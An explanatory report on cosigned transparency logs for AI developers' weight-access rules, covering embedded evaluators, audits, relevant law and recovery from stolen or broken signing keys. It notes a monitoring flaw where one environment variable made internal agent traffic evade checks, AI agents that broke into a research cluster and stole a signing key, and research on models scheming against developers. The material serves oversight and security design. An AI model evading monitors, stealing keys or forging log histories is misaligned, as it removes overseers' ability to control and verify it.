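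By contrast, the harm from misusing a model that stays on the developer's servers usually grows with use. Suppose v2 had let the administrator use an unreleased model without safeguards for three days. A daily reader would have raised the alarm after 34 hours at most, with more than half of the three days left. A permission that lasted only two hours would have ended before the daily reader saw it, though the on-call reviewer could have stopped it after 36 minutes.

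## Who could witness and read an AI developer's policy log

The on-call reviewer who needs 36 minutes to catch the administrator's new permission has to work for somebody, and somebody needs the power to stop the download. Witnesses can do neither job, because they never see the rules. A policy log therefore involves three jobs, each with different access:

| Job | What it requires | What it achieves |
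|---|---|---|
| Cosigning | The tree's size and root, and consistency proofs | Refuses checkpoints that conflict with earlier ones |
| Reading | The text and salt of every version, and answers from staff | Judges whether each change was legitimate |
| Acting | The reader's finding, and authority over the company | Suspends a permission, stops a transfer or punishes someone |

A developer should give these jobs to different organisations. If one organisation did all three, the developer could remove every check by ending one contract. With separate witnesses, a new reader could still verify that nobody had altered the history since the old reader left.

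### Seven candidates

The possible candidates have different strengths:

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Legal exposure | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public witness operators | High | Can run a witness, but not judge rules | Low, as they hold only hashes | Uncertain |
| Rival developers | Mixed | High | Competition law, if they read the rules | High |
| Evaluators of AI models | Mixed, as they need the developer's consent | High on AI, less proven on access control | Lawsuits and court orders | Depends on donors and access |
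| Audit firms | Mixed, as the client pays | High on access control, lower on AI | Professional liability | High |
| Regulators | High, unless the government wants access itself | Often short of specialists | Public-records requests | High, but policy can change |
| The board | Low to mixed | Low on technical detail | Directors' legal duties | High |
| Internal audit | Low | High on the company's own systems | Risk of dismissal | Depends on management |

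Public witness operators are the natural choice for cosigning the log. A court that seized their records would get the log's sizes, root hashes and dates, but not the rules. But most operators offer the service on a best-effort basis, so a developer would need multi-year contracts.

Rival developers could be useful witnesses because they have engineers on duty at all hours and little reason to protect a competitor's reputation. However, they could agree to cosign each other's false histories, so a list of seven witnesses with a quorum of five should include at most two rivals. Google's witness would be a weaker check on Anthropic than on OpenAI, because Google owns part of Anthropic. Rivals should never be allowed to read the log, because its rules could reveal unreleased projects.

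An evaluator and an audit firm would make a good pair of readers. The evaluator understands what someone could do with an unreleased model, and the audit firm has long experience of checking who can access which systems. Internal audit could help them by checking an administrator's claims, such as that the weights are moving to a new data centre. But internal audit can't be the only reader, because the senior executives who pose the greatest insider threat could overrule or dismiss its staff. For the same reason, neither internal audit nor the board should count towards the quorum of witnesses.

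### Embedded evaluators

In 2026, leading AI developers began to admit outsiders who could become readers of a policy log. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The first took place in March, when one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

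Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to giving evaluators permanent access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

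Those redaction rights are narrower than Anthropic's were in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where the company could remove any non-public information. METR still published a disagreement. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

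OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

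None of the subjects announced for these projects is the history of staff access rules:

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices, risks and incidents |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of agents |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of internal alignment tests |
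| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

METR's role at Anthropic is broad enough that its staff could ask who may copy Claude's weights. But METR's list of publications up to early November contains reviews of automated research, misalignment and agent monitoring, and no review of employees' permissions or how they changed. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives its evaluators some source code and monitoring records for work on alignment and model safeguards.

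Charnock and colleagues come closer to addressing access rules. They want every embedded assessment to examine internal security controls and AI agents' permissions, but they leave the protection of model weights for later assessments. Agents' permissions belong in a policy log too, because an agent that can read the weights can copy them as well as any engineer.

In METR's pilot at Anthropic, an embedded reader found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, caused the monitoring system to misclassify internal agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be checked. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A setting in a policy decision point can likewise change who gets access, so readers of a policy log need to know the developer's systems as well as its access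 rules.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. Apollo studies AI models that scheme against their developers, and its four claims at OpenAI all concern models, for example that training did not reward them for subverting their developer. The method would also suit access rules. A developer might claim that "at no time in March could more than six people copy the weights". To test this, an evaluator would need every policy version from March and a way to know that nobody has edited them since.

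A witnessed log would also help Apollo publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that for three days an administrator could copy the weights, an opened log entry with five cosignatures would be independent proof that the rules allowed it. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact confidential details.

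### Can evaluators be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

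The criticism about money is easier to answer, because donors pay for METR's work, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But AI companies do supply METR with model access and computing credits, and it needs their permission to enter the building. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the companies in that project could have left silently at any time.

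The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out protections against this dependence. More than 100 signatories want several evaluation organisations at each company, funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and direct contact with the board. They also want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. For a policy log, having several organisations matters most, because if a developer dismissed one, another would still have the same entries.

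The log could also make a reader's dismissal visible, though it could not prevent it. If readers sign a receipt for each version they open, and the developer logs those receipts, a missing receipt shows when a reader stopped seeing the rules.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Audits go further than most current evaluations by checking the company as a whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff. Theft of a model is among the risks they want audits to cover. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

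| Level | Status in January 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and their baseline for all frontier AI | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company |
| AAL-2 | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor sees more confidential information and takes less on trust |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted |
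| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception |

A policy log could help with the higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor who asks for the March rules may have to trust whatever file the administrator sends. A cosigned checkpoint would let the auditor check that file. The log covers only one kind of record, so ruling out deception about access would also take evidence from the servers.

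Brundage and colleagues also want audits to continue after the report comes out. They recommend automated monitoring of things that change quickly, including configuration drift, in which a system's settings gradually move away from their approved state. Findings should lapse as soon as an important assumption behind them stops being true. A policy log makes this simple for access rules. For example, the auditor attaches the hash of a policy version to the finding "six people can copy the weights". When the developer logs a new version, the finding lapses until the auditor reviews the change.

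Internal auditors could do much of this routine work, because they are already on site and can question the people who approved a change. Each month they could confirm that every approver remembers approving, and report exceptions to the board's audit committee and the outside reader at the same time, so that an executive could not suppress them. But internal auditors might not risk their jobs to report an executive, so the outside reader should open every version independently instead of waiting for them.

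### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

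These duties apply to a document far more general than an access policy. Suppose the fictional developer's framework promises that only authorised staff can copy model weights. On 14 March, v2 of the access policy authorises the administrator to copy them. The promise is still true as worded, so the developer has no new framework to publish. Three days later, v3 ends the permission. Someone who compared every framework published that spring would find no trace of either change, and in June the developer could give California a false account of the March rules.

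Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues describe as requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor might well ask for past access rules, but the administrator would have months between audits to edit them. The auditor could detect those edits if outside witnesses had kept checkpoints throughout the year.

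The European Union has stronger powers to demand records. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act's voluntary code of practice calls for independent external evaluators. It also asks developers to limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, and to audit that access at least every six months.

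A six-monthly audit of current permissions would almost certainly miss v2, which lasted three days. The Commission could ask for the March rules, and the threat of a fine might discourage a company from lying. But if the administrator has already rewritten v2, the company's lawyers might send the false version without knowing it. Without a cosigned checkpoint from March, the Commission would have nothing to compare it with.

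A legislature could require this without making any access rule public. The law would need to require developers to log commitments to every policy version, obtain cosignatures from independent witnesses, and open any version to the regulator within a few days of a request. None of the laws above imposes such a duty.

### Who could stop a bad change

Embedded evaluators can report a problem, but they depend on others to fix it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee accountable for responding, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to an oversight body. That body would be the board's Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues also want a way to take concerns to the government if those bodies fail. Transluce already has the right to raise disputes about its access or redactions directly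 with OpenAI's committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

A committee is far too slow to stop a download that takes 27 minutes. The reader could instead have one power, to withhold the signed receipt that the policy decision point needs before it loads a version widening access to the weights. The board committee could overrule the reader in writing, and the developer would log the decision with the directors' names. The reader could not obtain the weights or grant access to anyone. The company's usual approvers would also have to sign, because otherwise someone who stole the reader's signing key could approve a bad change.

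Boards can stop an administrator but may be less willing to stop a chief executive. If the executive benefits from a change to the access rules, the evaluator reading the log needs the right to notify a regulator without the company's permission, and the evaluator's contract should protect that right. Regulators can impose penalties and demand documents, so they are suited to acting on a finding even if they lack the staff to read every entry.

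### Objections and replies

Witnesses cost little, but paying people to read the log is expensive. Keeping one reader on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs even before holidays and illness. METR's entire team at Anthropic has six people. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a company liaison to reduce the burden of embedded assessments. For a policy log, delaying when new permissions to copy weights take effect would save more. With a four-day delay, readers could take weekends off, and only emergency changes would require someone on call.

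**Exposure of security details.** Readers would hold a list of access rules that a thief would want, and thieves do target evaluators. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can limit the damage from a theft by restricting who knows what, and METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality for this purpose. Keeping the rules inside the developer's building would be safer still. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work this way, in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and with read-only access to its systems.

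If someone reads the log on the developer's premises using a laptop the developer manages, an administrator could make it display a false v2 and report that every proof is valid. The reader should bring a computer that the developer doesn't control, with the witnesses' public keys already on it, and leave it in the locked room. The developer can disable the computer's network connection and check that no data leaves with the reader. The reader can carry in a fresh checkpoint each day.

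Courts could also force a reader to hand over its files. In one case, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators promise to warn the developer of such demands where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment. A reader that keeps its notes on the developer's premises would have less to hand over.

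**False assurance.** A company could advertise seven witnesses to customers who don't realise that none of the witnesses has read any of the rules. Evaluators' names can mislead in the same way, and SE Gyges suspects that embedding METR would serve to evade real oversight. Publishing the limits of each check would partly address this. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The readers of a policy log could publish how many versions the developer committed to, how many they opened, and how many of the board's secret test changes they caught. If a reader caught only two of ten test changes, customers would at least know that its checks offered little assurance.

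A government could order its own witness to cosign a false tree, perhaps in secret, and might also pressure private operators in its country. With a quorum of five out of seven witnesses, a developer can guard against this by choosing no more than two from any one country, which requires at least four countries. No single government could then use its witnesses to create a split view, or halt the log by ordering them to stop signing.

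A government reader poses a harder problem because the rule may itself give officials exclusive access to a model, the danger that Forethought describes. An official who reads the entry might then have orders to approve it. The developer would need a second reader outside that government, but a secrecy order could bar that reader from seeing or discussing the entry. The witnesses would still have a root covering the change, so a later court or legislature could demand that the developer reveal the entry.

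## What happens to the record when a signing key or signature scheme fails

A court that demands a policy version years later will need signatures to prove that the checkpoint covering it is genuine. Someone could steal a signing key, as the AI agents that broke into OpenAI's research cluster did in July 2026. Someone could also discover how to forge signatures without stealing a key, and in December 2026 a warning from US security agencies led some cryptographers to suspect that someone had.

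### What each key protects

| Key | Holder | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log key | The developer | The developer issued this root for a tree of this size |
| Witness keys | Seven outside organisations | The witness found the root consistent with its own record, at the stated time |
| Approvers' keys | Staff outside the administrator's team | The approver agreed to this policy text |
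| Reader's key | The outside reader | The reader received the opened text |

The administrator in the example already controls the log key, so the design has to withstand misuse of that key. Someone who steals the key and signs R7′, the root that covers the altered v2, gets no cosignatures, because the witnesses have R7 on record.

The thief can, however, add a new entry. If the log has size two, the thief can sign a tree of size three containing that entry, and the witnesses will cosign it because it extends R2. The policy decision point still refuses any rule that widens access to the weights unless it has the approvers' signatures and the reader's receipt. The developer discovers the theft at its next submission, when the witnesses reply that they already have a tree of size three.

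A stolen log key also makes it harder to assign blame. Two conflicting checkpoints no longer prove that the developer lied, since a thief may have signed one of them. A developer that wanted to disown v2 could falsely claim that its key was stolen. That excuse would be weak in June, because the developer had by then built v3 to v6 on the tree it was disowning.

### Stolen witness keys

In the quorum formula, a stolen witness key counts as a colluding witness. With a quorum of five out of seven, and a thief who also has the log key, the limits are:

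| Stolen witness keys | False histories that could reach the quorum |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None that conflict with the true one |
| 3 or 4 | A split view, an old checkpoint made to look fresh, or in some cases a rewritten past |
| 5 or more | Any history, with any dates |

A thief with three witnesses' keys can rewrite the past only with cosignatures from witnesses that have fallen behind. Suppose two witnesses went offline on 13 March and still have size two on record, while the other five cosigned everything up to v6. A thief with the keys of three of those five could send the two returning witnesses a tree with an altered v2. Both would accept it as an extension of R2 and cosign it, and the thief would add the other three cosignatures with the stolen keys. The developer should therefore send returning witnesses the current checkpoint at once, and investigators should ask all seven witnesses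 for their records, not just five.

The owner of a stolen key may not know about the theft. If each witness publishes every checkpoint it cosigns, outsiders can spot a cosignature that the witness never made.

### A broken signature scheme

A quorum helps because stealing five keys is harder than stealing one. If all the witnesses use the same signature scheme, a flaw in that scheme removes this protection. Software derives a public key from a private key by a calculation that should be infeasible to reverse. Someone who could reverse it could compute all seven witnesses' private keys from the published list of public keys.

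The administrator could then fabricate the log for the whole spring. The false history would have a harmless v2 and hourly checkpoints since 2 March, each with seven plausibly dated cosignatures. It could also include a forged approval from a colleague. An investigator without an older copy of the log could not tell the false history from the real one.

Forged cosignatures would also defeat the load-time check. The administrator could give the policy decision point a tree that no real witness had received, and an unlogged rule would take effect.

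### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the officials added that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name any algorithm.

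The NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for includes EdDSA, the family of signature schemes that Ed25519 belongs to, and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. It doesn't include RSA, an older scheme based on a different mathematical problem. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and the one behind Ed25519, are likely broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda also expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

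Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, was more cautious in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026). He would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA.

The next day Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives no technical reason. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) says the rule "backs Filippo" [Valsorda], though nobody had revealed what the advance was. According to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, assumed that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system and that there might be an "immediate but narrow threat". AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic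 standard after NSA warning* (2026) notes that Mozilla had no inside information.

Other evidence is thin. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 had been broken, but did not know the details. The cryptographer Adam Back replied that the NSA's approved list had excluded P-256 since 2015. The technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in use, but saw no immediate threat.

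Experts also disagree about RSA. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes RSA's continued approval as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, the problem RSA relies on. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, as saying that the company had received a briefing and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA and the elliptic curve P-384 are therefore reasonable only as temporary replacements.

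The uncertainty matters for a policy log because many transparency logs and witnesses use the suspect schemes. The 2013 specification for certificate logs allows P-256 or RSA, and C2SP's original cosignatures use Ed25519. According to a design document, Sigsum supports only Ed25519 signatures and deliberately has no option to switch algorithms. That keeps the software simple, but a break in Ed25519 would require a new version of the protocol. Google's announcement covers certificate authorities' keys but doesn't mention logs' keys.

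The attack may also take a lot of resources. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, infers this from Chrome's decision to block only certificate authorities' keys, and reasons that a key is a better target the longer it lasts and the more it signs for. A witness key that serves thousands of logs for years would therefore be a good target. Hurst stresses that it is not publicly known whether the attack works on other curves of the same size, so it is unclear whether Ed25519 is safe.

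Even if forging a signature were expensive, that would do little to protect a policy log, since the people it guards against include heads of state. AsiaOne reports that the *Financial Times* attributed the discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, two of the developers whose histories most need checking may be among the first organisations able to forge a witness's signature.

### Cosignatures with ML-DSA

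The NSA's preferred replacement is ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on lattices, a kind of mathematical grid. By April 2026, C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures* specified an ML-DSA-44 cosignature and recommended it for new deployments:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Covers the witness's name | No | Yes |
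| Covers extra lines that the log adds to a checkpoint | Yes | No |

Five of the new signatures take up about 12 kilobytes, which is trivial for a policy decision point that loads a few versions a day. But the format lets a witness set the time to zero, in which case the witness isn't attesting that the tree is the largest it has seen. The policy decision point must reject such cosignatures, or it could accept an old checkpoint as current.

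Anthropic's lattice result of 30 November doesn't seem to threaten ML-DSA in practice. SMBlog suggests that using it would take an impractically large quantum computer, and the US standards agency NIST remains confident in its post-quantum standards. A cautious developer could still require both kinds of cosignature from each witness, so a forger would have to break two unrelated schemes.

The witnesses' keys should be replaced before the log's, because as long as the witnesses' keys are sound, an attacker who can forge the log's signature can do no more than one who has stolen the log's key. Verifiers must also stop accepting the old cosignatures as sufficient by themselves. Hurst makes the same point about certificates, where anyone who still trusts an old root is exposed even after installing its replacement.

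### What remains after a break

None of the December warnings concerned SHA-256, which the Merkle tree depends on, so inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and salted commitments still work. If investigators have the true R7, they can still show that an altered v2 is false, but they can no longer prove that R7 is the true root.

A witness with its own copy of R7 can contradict the administrator's invented history, but it can no longer prove its case with its old signature, because anyone, including the witness, might have forged it. Outsiders have to take the witness's word. If seven independent organisations produce the same root from their own files, that is strong evidence, though a government could still pressure several of them. A root printed in an old newspaper is better evidence because it never depended on a signature.

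Planners have usually treated signatures as less urgent than encryption, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later but can't use a future forgery to log in today. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that the US deadlines set in June 2026 are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures on the most important government systems. Audit records are an exception to this order because their old signatures have to convince people years later.

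### Renewing the March evidence

The developer can preserve the old evidence by having the witnesses cosign the latest checkpoint under a secure scheme before anyone can forge signatures under the old one. One new set of cosignatures is enough, because changing any earlier entry would change the latest root.

Suppose the witnesses add ML-DSA cosignatures to the checkpoint of size seven, R7, on 1 June, and in December the administrator becomes able to forge Ed25519 signatures. The administrator could then forge a March checkpoint, R3′, with an altered v2 and seven cosignatures that pass verification. But R7 doesn't extend R3′, so the administrator would also have to break SHA-256 or forge five ML-DSA signatures.

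This protects the contents and order of the entries but not their dates. The evidence that v2 entered the log between noon on 13 March and 2 a.m. on 14 March is in the old cosignatures, which the tree doesn't contain. The developer can add them before the renewal:

1. Collect every checkpoint and cosignature since 2 March in one archive. With hourly cosignatures from seven witnesses, that is about 15,300 cosignatures, or 1.1 megabytes.
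2. Have each witness confirm that its cosignatures in the archive are genuine.
3. Log v7, which repeats the rules of v6 and includes the archive's hash.
4. Have the witnesses cosign the new checkpoint, of size eight, with ML-DSA.

Investigators can then ignore any Ed25519 cosignature from the spring that isn't in the archive. The approvers' signatures need no separate treatment because they are inside the entries.

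Renewal is hard to time because whoever finds an attack may keep it secret. A late renewal still helps if the witness is honest, because the witness will sign what is in its own files, regardless of any forgeries in circulation. But if the witness has become dishonest by then, its March signature can no longer be used to prove that it is lying. Renewal takes so little effort that a developer should do it at the first credible warning.

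### Changing keys without losing the history

Under *tlog witness*, witnesses identify a log by its origin line, the name at the top of each checkpoint, and keep a list of the log keys they accept. A developer can therefore change its key without changing the log's name or tree. In a routine change, it can announce the new key in a log entry and sign checkpoints with both keys for a few days before the witnesses drop the old one.

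After a signing key is stolen, a signature from it can't authenticate the new key, because the thief could have made that signature. Witness operators should confirm the new key by another route, such as a call to two named directors. They must also keep the log's old size and root on record. If a witness registered the new key as a new log, it would have no earlier size and root to compare with and would accept R7′. An administrator could falsely report a theft to get R7′ accepted this way.

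Replacing a witness's key means changing the list of witness keys on every policy decision point and monitor. The witness should carry its records over to the new key.

### When a witness closes

IPng Networks promises to run its witnesses only until December 2029, so a log that lasts longer has to plan for witnesses leaving. If one of seven witnesses closes and the quorum stays at five, the log can withstand only one more absence. Someone could still sign with the closed witness's key, so its operator should destroy the key and verifiers should remove it from their lists. With six witnesses left, a split view would need four colluding witnesses (2 × 5 − 6) instead of three.

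A new witness has no record, like one that has been reset, so an administrator who supplied its first checkpoint could start it on R7′. The new witness should start from a checkpoint that at least five existing witnesses confirm directly. The developer should replace witnesses one at a time, because three new witnesses started from a false checkpoint would be as dangerous as three colluding ones. The departing witness should give its old checkpoints to the others.

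### Moving to a new log

Certificate logs offer little guidance on moving a history, because operators can close a log once all its certificates have expired. Old access rules stay important for as long as someone might investigate a leak. A developer that needs new log software or a new entry format could link the two logs:

1. Freeze the access rules and add a last entry, v8, to the old log. It repeats the current rules and gives the new log's name and public key.
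2. Obtain cosignatures on the final checkpoint, of size nine, after which the witnesses refuse to extend the old log.
3. Start the new log with an entry that contains the current rules, the final checkpoint and its cosignatures.
4. Switch every policy decision point and monitor to the new log, then lift the freeze.

The freeze prevents the administrator from slipping in a rule between the two logs. If someone deliberately left a policy decision point on the old log, it would run out of fresh cosignatures within two hours.

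To prove what v2 permitted, an investigator would then need two inclusion proofs. One connects v2 to the old log's final root and takes four hashes. The other connects the entry containing that root to a current checkpoint of the new log, and takes at most 14 hashes if the new log has 10,000 entries. Together they take up at most 576 bytes. Building the first proof requires the old log's hashes, so the developer should give copies of them to several outside organisations before it shuts down the old server.
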